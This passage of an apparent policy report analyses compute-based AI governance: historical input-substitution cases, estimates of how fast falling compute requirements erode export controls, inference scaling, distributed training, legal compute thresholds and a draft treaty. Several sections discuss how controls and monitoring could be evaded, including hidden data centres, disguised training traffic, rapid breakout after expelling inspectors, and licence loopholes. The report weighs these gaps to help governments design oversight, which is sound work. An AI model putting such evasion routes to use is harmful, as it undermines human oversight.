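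Less capable AI chips are comparable to low-grade uranium ore. A state that wants a capability enough will use more of a worse input and pay the extra cost, so a control that relies on the alternative being uneconomic may not stop it. The comparison fails in two respects. First, uranium turned out to be plentiful and widespread, as Ding and Dafoe note, so states could find it by prospecting, whereas advanced chip factories have to be built. Second, a bomb built five years late still gives a state the capability it wanted, but a developer trying to match the best AI models has to catch up while those models keep improving.

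### Russian gas

In 2021 Germany got about 55% of its imported natural gas from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the German government had to decide whether to stop buying it. The head of BASF warned that a sudden stop could destroy the German economy. *What if?*, a paper published that March by Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists, estimated the cost at between 0.5% and 3% of national income. Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed such models on television as irresponsible.

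The CES formula used earlier for compute and researchers illustrates their disagreement. In a hypothetical case, gas accounts for 1% of national spending and a cut-off removes 30% of the gas.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in national output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.04 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% |

The economists only needed the elasticity for the whole country to be slightly above zero, and a country can import glass, burn coal in its power stations and turn down its thermostats. An engineer may still be right that a glass furnace cannot run without gas, and the elasticity for that furnace over a few weeks may be zero.

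Germany never imposed an embargo, but Russia cut gas deliveries from June 2022 and stopped them through the main pipeline at the end of August. Germans used roughly a fifth less gas the following winter than in earlier years. Energy-intensive industries cut output by well over a tenth in 2022, but total industrial output fell far less. Some chemical companies bought ammonia abroad instead of making it. The German economy grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023. In *The Power of Substitution* (2023), Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann conclude that the original forecast held up well. Moll and Schularick helped write that forecast, but the figures for output and gas use support their conclusion.

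The actual stop was easier to withstand than the one the economists had analysed. They considered a stop in spring, but it came about five months later, after Germany had filled much of its storage, partly with Russian gas. The winter was mild. The government spent heavily to protect households and companies from high prices, and Europe outbid poorer countries for shipments of liquefied gas. Germany opened its first import terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022, less than four months after the pipeline stopped.

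Germany could switch suppliers that quickly because gas is sold on a world market and Norwegian, Qatari and American gas are interchangeable. No government could order all of those sellers to refuse Germany. Suppliers of AI chips, however, will all refuse a buyer as long as their governments cooperate. Software written for one maker's chips also needs work before it runs well on another's. The German case is therefore a reason to doubt an industry's claim that nothing can replace an input, but it does not suggest that a chip buyer could find new suppliers within months.

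### Rare earths

Rare earths are seventeen metals with similar chemistry. Neodymium and praseodymium go into the strong permanent magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep those magnets working at high temperatures.

China's share of the rare-earth magnet supply chain grows at each stage. It accounted for 60% of mined magnet rare earths and 91% of refined output in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The National. The agency has put its share of permanent magnets at about 94%. In the earlier formula for supplier power, with an elasticity of 3 between suppliers, losing China as a supplier would multiply a buyer's costs by 1.6 for ore, 3.3 for refined metals and 4.1 for magnets.

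Refining is the bottleneck because the metals occur together and are very hard to separate. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and repeatedly mixes the solution with an organic liquid that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour. If each pass raised the ratio of one metal to the other by half, getting from equal parts to 99.9% purity would take 18 passes. Real plants need far more, because they also have to recover the second metal and repeat the process for the others. Operators must adjust every stage to the ore and dispose of acidic and sometimes radioactive waste. For years, the owner of Mountain Pass, the main American mine, shipped its concentrated ore to China for refining. Another mine would not have helped American magnet makers without another refinery.

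In 2010 China produced about 97% of the world's mined rare earths. It cut export quotas by about 40% that year, and in September, during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a fishing boat captain, shipments to Japan stopped for about two months. China denied imposing an embargo. Prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold by mid-2011. Japanese factories largely kept running, though many commentators had expected serious damage to the country's manufacturing. Oil refiners and glass polishers used less, magnet makers reduced the dysprosium in their products, and smugglers evaded the quotas. Most of the price increase had disappeared by 2013.

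Those users adapted within about two years, which removed much of the reason to build a replacement supply. Molycorp, which had reopened Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015. The Australian company Lynas survived with Japanese government support and opened a refinery in Malaysia, which helped reduce Japan's dependence on China. But most users returned to cheap Chinese metal, and fifteen years later China still did nine-tenths of the refining.

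China used this position again in April 2025, when it required export licences for seven rare earths during a tariff dispute with the United States. Magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week. In October China greatly widened the controls. According to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), China paused the October measures for a year in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and on 9 November 2026 extended the pause to 10 January 2027. The April licensing rules stayed in place.

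China has also suspended its December 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. VOA (2026) reports that China extended this suspension from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that general licensing requirements and the ban on exports to American military users remain. American officials were still pressing China over mineral supplies in November 2026, nineteen months after the April 2025 controls, which suggests that the United States did not yet have enough supply from elsewhere.

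Of all these inputs, rare earths are the most like AI chips, because in both industries the supplier's power comes from difficult processing, and a buyer needs working factories as much as raw materials. But China has always soon restored at least part of the supply, so nobody knows how quickly its customers would build refineries if they expected the denial to last. American controls on advanced chips have been in force since 2022, and they give Chinese companies a steadier reason to build alternatives than China gave Japanese companies in 2010.

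### What makes substitution quick or slow

Having an existing alternative seems to matter most in these cases. Germany had a working ammonia plant in 1914, in 1943 its engineers knew how to use plain bearings, and in 2022 tankers were already carrying liquefied gas to other European ports. All three substitutions took months. The Soviet Union had to find and develop mines, which took years, and replacing Chinese refining has taken even longer.

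Publishing a process is not enough for others to copy it if much of the skill comes from practice. The chemistry of rare-earth separation is in textbooks, but a new refinery can spend years learning to produce pure metal at a tolerable cost. Ding and Dafoe cite a study of stealth aircraft which found that the knowledge was so embedded in organisations that a rival could not acquire it through licences, stolen blueprints or even kidnapped engineers. Chip manufacturing is probably more like stealth aircraft than plain bearings. A new factory can buy machines and hire experienced staff, and still throw away most of its chips while it learns.

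Stockpiles and advance warning give the user time to acquire such skills. Germany's stored gas covered the months before its first import terminal opened. The Trust worked in secret so that the Soviet Union would get no warning, but Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy at the British embassy in Washington, was passing on some of the Trust's information. Warning is especially valuable to a chip buyer because chips are not used up as they run. If a company normally buys 50,000 a month and doubles its orders for the six months before a control takes effect, it starts the shortage with 300,000 extra chips.

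When an input is a small share of a user's costs, the user can pay almost any price for what remains. A carmaker will pay ten times as much for a few hundred grams of magnet rather than stop selling cars. But a small share also gives users little reason to prepare, and a small market attracts few new suppliers, which partly explains why refining stayed in China after 2010. Chips, by contrast, are a large part of an AI developer's costs. A developer cannot easily absorb a tenfold price increase, but it has always had a reason to get more from each chip, and a company that could make a good substitute would have a very large market.

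### Responses other than substitution

A state that cannot replace an input may try to take control of its source. Japan got 80% of its oil from the United States before being cut off in 1941, according to Ding and Dafoe, and the embargo precipitated the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to VoxEU. Fear of blockade also contributed to Hitler's plan to seize Soviet farmland and oilfields. A state may also withhold something its opponent needs, as China has done with rare earths.

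Denial can also make people accept more hardship. VoxEU argues that attacks on an economy tend to stiffen resistance, because angry civilians put up with substitutes they would refuse in peacetime. Estimates of substitution based on peacetime prices may therefore be too low. A government that barely supported its chip industry before a control may pay for years of losses afterwards, because it now considers the industry vital to national survival.

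A country can defeat a control that allows some uses of an input and forbids others by reallocating its own resources. During the Second World War the United States sent Britain and the Soviet Union about $50 billion of aid under the Lend-Lease programme, solely to support the fight against their common enemies. The supplies partly replaced things the Soviet Union would have made itself, so Soviet planners could move some of their own resources into consumption and investment. A licence that permits chip exports only for civilian use has the same weakness. If a country imports 10,000 chips for hospitals that would otherwise have used 10,000 of its own, it can give its own chips to its army without breaking the licence.

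## Estimating how long dependence on compute lasts

A developer short of compute can escape part of its dependence by waiting, whereas Germany had to build ammonia plants to escape its dependence on Chilean nitrates. Researchers around the world keep finding ways to train the same capability with fewer operations. An assessor therefore has to estimate how soon a capability will need so little compute that a control no longer covers it.

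### A worked estimate

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and a government can deny its target that much compute but not 10^24 operations. The lower figure is roughly what a customer can rent from cloud companies at short notice. Epoch AI calculates that 1,000 H100s running for two months at 30% of their peak speed perform on the order of 10^24 operations, and cloud companies often rent out hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks to months. The control on this capability lasts until the compute needed to train it has fallen a hundredfold.

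If the requirement falls by a factor r every year, the time it takes to fall by a factor G is

ln(G) / ln(r) years

Published estimates of r range from about 2 to 60.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (r) | What researchers measured | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Combined effect of individual methods, 2012–2023 | 6.2 |
| 3 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 4.2 |
| 6 | The most capable models at each date, on many tests | 2.6 |
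| 9 | The most efficient models at each date, on many tests | 2.1 |
| 16 to 60 | Catching up with known levels of capability, 2023–2025 | 1.7 to 1.1 |

Tightening the control to deny the target even 10^23 operations would add 2.1 years if requirements fall threefold a year, but less than seven months if they fall sixtyfold. The target may also acquire more compute. If the amount it can get doubles every year while requirements fall threefold, the gap between them shrinks sixfold a year, and the control lasts 2.6 years instead of 4.2.

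### Where the rates come from

The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* uses over 200 results from language models on two standard collections of text, scored by how well each model predicts the next word. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so a hundredfold fall could take from 2.8 to 7.8 years. The estimate covers only the main training run and leaves out later refinement.

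Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain this study's 22,000-fold total gain method by method. Their reconstruction gives a slower rate, a factor of 2.1 a year, for runs at the compute frontier. For very small runs of 10^16 operations, the total gain over the period might be only about twentyfold, which is less than chips improved in a decade. If methods save less compute at smaller scales, the compute required for a fixed capability should fall more slowly as it shrinks, and the formula, which holds r constant, would underestimate how long the control lasts.

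Other estimates are close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about threefold from another paper by Gundlach's group. That paper used open-weight models and subtracted the effect of cheaper hardware.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about sixfold. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

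capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much additional compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Leading developers have added compute and improved their methods at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within each family differ in size but share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

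The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a k of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range for k runs from 1, at which the compute requirement never falls and the control never expires, to 50, at which the control lasts 1.2 years. They also assume that methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach's experiments contradict.

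The highest estimate, 16× to 60× per year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. The analysis fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently, and included refinement after the main training run. In the online discussion of the paper, one participant thought that 16× to 26× was a reasonable range for the yearly fall in compute needed to reach a given test score, but an overestimate of progress in methods.

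An assessor should consider all of these estimates rather than choose one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. That would matter for a control, because a rival can read about a published method but may not have access to a private dataset.

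### Why catching up is faster than leading

Estimates of frontier progress compare the best models of successive years, while estimates of catch-up progress measure the least compute anyone later uses to reach a capability level that has already been reached. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a difference of this kind in their own data, where their rate rose from 6 to 9 when they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

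Part of the difference comes from the developers' aims. A company trying to be first may use far more compute than it needs, because finding a more efficient method would take time. A later developer knows that level of capability can be reached, can read what others have published, and often has a reason to use less compute.

The later developer can also learn from the leader's model through distillation. Its own training run may use little compute, but counting only that run omits the compute that went into the leader's model. Ho, Denain and colleagues removed distilled models from their data for this reason.

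Test scores can also exaggerate how far small recent models have caught up with older ones. Developers may train models for well-known tests, and test questions can end up in the training data, so a small recent model may match an older one's score without being as useful. Recent models also often reason for longer before they answer, so some of the compute that seems to have disappeared from training has moved to inference.

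For a control meant to delay a rival, the catch-up rate is usually the right one, because the rival can use published methods and other developers' models. But if a treaty stopped everyone from training more capable models, nobody would have a stronger model to distil, so a rate of sixty measured while leaders were advancing quickly would be much too high.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

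*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) also accounts for the falling price of hardware. The number of operations AI chips perform per dollar has doubled about every two years, or grown about 1.4-fold a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the cost of that capability falls 4.2-fold a year, and one that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in 3.2 years. In one of the paper's examples, the cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Chip controls can deny a buyer the cheaper hardware, but not the better methods that other developers publish.

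Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer, including those already in the lead, gets more performance for the same money.

Suppose one developer can use 10^26 operations, another 10^25 and a small group 10^23. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the second developer reaches the leader's present level in 2.1 years and the small group in 6.3. But after 2.1 years, the leader can use the same 10^26 operations to train a model that would have taken 10^27 at the start. As long as the leader has ten times the second developer's compute, it stays 2.1 years ahead. Faster progress in methods shortens that lead to 1.3 years at a sixfold yearly rate and under seven months at sixtyfold.

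The model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that developers use only AI models they have trained themselves. In practice, leaders have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret. Both lengthen their lead. But if they publish their weights, others get the capability immediately.

Some applications also have a performance ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further compute gained the leaders very little and everyone else could catch up. In contests such as financial trading, however, a slight advantage over a competitor can be worth a great deal.

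### Delaying others and preventing a capability

By the same arithmetic, a control that cuts a rival's compute to a tenth keeps the rival 2.1 years behind at a threefold annual rate, for as long as the difference in compute lasts. This may be enough for a defence ministry that wants its systems to stay ahead of another country's.

A lag is less useful if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. A group that wants help making a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread the critical period. A control that extends this period by two years is valuable if governments use the time to prepare defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or having software companies fix weaknesses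 that leading models find.

A better model won't always make defence possible. Pilz and colleagues note that an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If a capability strongly favours attackers, a government may want to keep it from existing at all, which would mean stopping even the leading developers from building it.

A limit on training compute would have to keep falling to maintain its original margin of safety. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^25 operations because its negotiators believe that a dangerous capability takes 10^26. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer that obeys the limit can reach the capability in 2.1 years. To keep the original tenfold margin, the treaty members would have to lower the limit to 3.7 × 10^23 operations after three years, or to 4.6 ×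 10^22 if the annual factor is six.

Barnett accepts this and adds that inspectors would need to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. He thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. If a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, control through compute would probably become infeasible. A good card can perform about 10^21 operations in a year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, the requirement would fall to that level in 10.5 years if it shrank threefold a year, and in 6.4 years if it shrank sixfold. Nobody knows whether the trend can continue that far, since some capabilities may have a minimum requirement well above what one card can do.

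A strict limit on compute might slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, because methods that help mainly at large scale may look unremarkable in the small experiments the limit allows. A rate measured while compute budgets were rising fourfold or fivefold a year may therefore not hold once a treaty freezes them.

### Compute spent at inference

All these estimates concern training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what happens if developers improve performance mainly by spending more compute at inference. He cites research suggesting that ten times more inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times more compute in the main training run. An earlier version of his analysis, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb that works in powers of ten:

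effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^26.8. By the same rule, about 700 times the inference compute makes up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. The control in the worked example would already have stopped working against anyone who needs only a few very good answers and can pay for the extra inference.

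Additional inference compute helps most with work whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and with long, multi-step tasks. The gains often level off after compute has increased by a few powers of ten, although developers keep finding ways to go further. For example, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

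#### Inference in deployment

If most of the additional inference happens when customers use the model, chips become more important after training. A model that needs 100 times as much compute per task can do only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. A shortage of chips would therefore limit how widely a rival could use even a stolen or open-weight model.

Yet Ord expects chip export controls, monitoring of data centres and checks on cloud customers to become less effective at stopping the spread of AI. A large training run works best in one place, whereas inference can happen in many smaller data centres run by many companies. A country that wants AI to do the work of millions of people benefits less from this than a user with one difficult question, because the country needs a very large number of chips wherever it puts them.

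Training thresholds become less reliable in this case, because a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. The most capable systems will probably still combine a large training run with a lot of inference, so a threshold would still identify many of them.

#### Inference inside training

Developers can also use inference to produce better training material. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network picked out promising moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead, which produced better play than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and repeated the process with the improved network.

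After 29 million games, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Training had given the network much of the skill that at first came only from search.

If this works for language models, developers will spend large amounts of compute before release, and customers will get good answers with little inference. Stolen or published weights would again provide most of the capability, so chip controls would have to target training. Training thresholds would be more effective than in the deployment case, provided they count the inference used to make training data. Outsiders might know less, though, because a developer could improve a model many times before releasing anything.

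Ord is unsure that it will work as well for language as for Go, because Go has clear rules and a winner, which most uses of language lack. He also notes that xAI's Grok 4 used about 10^26 operations for refinement after the main training run, apparently without greatly improving performance.

### Training across distant sites

Monitoring large data centres would achieve less if developers could train leading models on many small clusters. Large companies already spread training over several sites. Google, for example, trained Gemini Ultra across more than one of its data centres in 2023, but those sites are large enough for inspectors to find easily.

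Training runs that connect smaller, independently owned clusters over the internet are still far behind the frontier. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion training tokens, took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 0.5% of the 10^26 that the largest training runs probably exceeded in 2025.

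Compute grew about eightfold between those two runs, in less than a year and a half. Compute for leading models has recently grown at a similar pace, so there is no sign here that the gap is closing, although two runs are very little evidence. Better methods can still bring today's capabilities within reach of smaller runs. If they cut the compute needed threefold each year, a run the size of Covenant-72B could train a capability that now needs 10^26 operations 4.9 years from now, and larger runs could do it sooner.

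Barnett notes that both leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on distributed training. Governments could respond by limiting the memory or size of clusters exempt from monitoring, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Those limits would bring many more owners of ordinary hardware under the rules, and a competent developer might be able to disguise its traffic.

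### How governments could lose the option of restraint

Barnett identifies fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, including distributed training, and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in algorithms; new paradigms and greater use of inference; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of models that can operate and spread on their own |
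| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Evasion of hardware monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

All five pathways in the top row involve methods or models that no one can withdraw once they spread. Chips are easier to recover, at least in principle, and Barnett considers new production easier to track than chips already sold. He therefore recommends that governments locate existing chips and keep the supply chain concentrated while they decide whether they want restraint.

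Barnett assigned the ratings by his own judgement, without a scoring method, and some are debatable. He rates the refusal to accept verification as reversible, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. But he thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections for AI. If they changed their minds only after a dangerous model had spread, their agreement would come too late.

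Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return on any of these pathways. For example, there is no agreed number of untracked chips above which restraint becomes impossible. He concludes that governments should act early. The same reasoning would support early action against almost any danger with an unknown threshold, so its strength depends on how likely the danger is and how burdensome early action would be.

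Control through compute looks more promising at the frontier, because leading developers still rely on having more compute each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year. In their formula, a fivefold yearly increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27, which is close to the remaining 0.25. On these figures, a freeze on training compute would roughly halve the rate of progress. This estimate is very uncertain, because better methods could contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

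The supply of compute was also still growing quickly in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice the compute it shipped in the second. The third-quarter shipments exceeded Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025.

Epoch AI doubts that developers can keep up this growth. A small developer can rent chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new leading chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. On that basis, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030. Such a slowdown would reduce what the leaders gain from additional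 compute each year, while better methods would continue to let developers with far fewer chips achieve existing capabilities.

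## Choosing where to apply the control and checking compliance

A government that wants to control AI through compute while AI still depends on it has to decide where to apply a rule. It can regulate the machines that make chips, the sale of chips, the data centres that house them, the training of large models or the use of finished ones. A rule near the start of this chain needs only a few companies to cooperate, but it takes years to have its full effect and restricts harmless users along with dangerous ones. Near the end, a regulator can stop a single project the same day, but must first find it among everyone who owns suitable chips.

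### Five places to act

| Stage | What a government can do | Who has to cooperate | What gets past the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | License exports of machines, parts and repairs | A few equipment makers and their governments, mainly the United States, the Netherlands and Japan | Machines already installed, and the chips they go on to produce |
| Chip sales | License exports, register each chip, require proof of its location | A few chip designers and manufacturers, but many resellers and importing countries | Chips sold before the rule or resold in secret |
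| Data centres and cloud rental | Inspect sites; make providers identify customers, report large jobs and suspend service | Every large provider and every country that hosts one | Owners who use their own chips; customers who find a provider elsewhere |
| Large training runs | Require reports, safety tests or permission; prohibit the largest runs | The few leading developers and their governments | Dangerous small models; cheap further training of existing models |
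| Inference | Restrict access to a model, monitor what chips are running | Everyone who has the weights and a few chips | Almost any use of an open-weight or stolen model |

Equipment controls limit how many chips a country can make in future, but don't affect the chips it already has. Chip-making machines need regular maintenance, so a government can also restrict repairs. An American bill called the Match Act would originally have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that a softer version would only make them ask for American permission. Under the bill, American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies directly.

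Data centres are the most versatile place to act, but a customer suspended by one provider may be able to rent from another in a country without the rule. A developer with its own data centre has no provider to suspend it.

Inference is the hardest stage to control, because once others have a model's weights, a regulator would have to watch small clusters everywhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, found almost no published work on using hardware controls to govern inference.

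A government can apply controls at several stages at once, but the controls tend to miss the same violations. A smuggled chip in a private data centre, for example, is missing from both export records and cloud companies' records. This overlap means two controls that each miss a fifth of violations will together miss more than the one in 25 expected if their failures were independent.

### Compute thresholds in law

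Most laws on advanced AI apply to large training runs, which they identify by a compute threshold. A developer can estimate how many operations a run will take before starting it, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, test the model (partly by attacking it as a malicious user might), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These requirements are in addition to the documentation and copyright duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it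 because of its capabilities.

Executive Order 14110, issued by the United States in 2023, set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above it had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 chips performing 10^15 each, had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order also called for cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. It is no longer in force, but two states have since used the 10^26 threshold.

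California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a report on each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires developers to seek permission to train or release a model.

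There are good reasons to move a fixed threshold in either direction. Leading developers use more compute every year, so more models cross 10^25, including some that are no longer exceptional. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. But a given capability takes less compute every year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The right direction depends on whether the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models at any given time or every model with a particular dangerous capability.

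### Dangerous models below the threshold

Research by Puri, which Ansari reviews, supports the earlier objection that a threshold misses dangerous models trained with little compute, and that lowering it to catch them would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and commercial work.

The American order partly allowed for this. It set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, exceeded that threshold at about 10^24 operations, though AlphaFold 2 would have been under it.

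Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, which then determines the developer's further duties. A regulator can examine a large model, find it harmless and impose no further duties, but the filter can miss small dangerous models, which then go unexamined. For those, a legislator needs rules that don't depend on compute, such as the Commission's power to designate individual models, or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The filter is still useful because new general capabilities tend to appear first in the largest models, and there are few enough of those to test each one.

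### A treaty with a much lower limit

Proposals for international agreements generally use lower thresholds than legislation does, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). An early draft treaty, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with member states reviewing the threshold at least once a year.

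The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. Their treaty starts with the United States and China, each with a veto, and aims to bring in every other country.

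The table compares the draft's thresholds with those in domestic law. The last column assumes that an H100 averages 10^15 operations per second, which Scher and colleagues consider optimistic but realistic with low-precision arithmetic.

| Operations | Where it applies | What it triggers | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run | 1 to 2 |
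| 10^23 | Draft treaty, for further training of existing models | Prohibition | 13 |
| 10^23 | US order of 2023, for biological models | Reporting | 13 |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty | Prohibition | 130 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 1,300 |
| 10^26 | US order of 2023; California; New York | Reporting or publication | 13,000 |

The treaty would have prohibited training runs as large as some that developers had already completed when it was drafted. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could have kept running such models, but training another would have required a special exemption. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

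To enforce the thresholds, the treaty would give governments 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Each government would update its register of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.

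The limit of 16 chips helps enforce the prohibition more than it helps enforce the lower thresholds. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a forbidden run on an unmonitored cluster would be very slow. But they would pass 10^22 in about a week and 10^23 in 73 days, with no inspector present. For small runs, the treaty would therefore depend heavily on people obeying the law.

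Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to give the same protection. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Barnett adds that a government might find it hard to recruit leading researchers into a secret programme unnoticed. He also warns that governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes,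 even when they have nothing to hide.

### How quickly a signatory could break the treaty

The treaty lets members keep their chips so that people can go on using existing models. That leaves little time to respond if a government expels the inspectors. A data centre with 100,000 H100s averaging 10^15 operations a second each could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours, and 10^26 in about twelve days. The hypothetical enrichment plant discussed earlier would need six months to produce enough uranium for one bomb.

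Scher and colleagues accept that this is a weakness. If governments destroyed existing chips and shut down the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this approach because it would be much more costly and harder to agree on. Instead, they rely on inspectors who are always present and governments willing to act quickly, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as disabling a data centre.

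Hidden data centres are a separate problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. A site half that size could reach 10^24 operations in a little over two days, and 10^26 in about eight months. To find smaller sites, the treaty would depend on each government searching its own territory while foreign inspectors, who could demand inspections at short notice, observed. Rivals will reasonably doubt that a government would search thoroughly for chips it had hidden itself.

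The draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to run. If one is not, governments would have to control inference too. The brief American restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 suggests that this assumption may not hold much longer. The drafters say that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they propose building up to one in stages, starting with transparency measures.

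### Keeping chips from non-state groups

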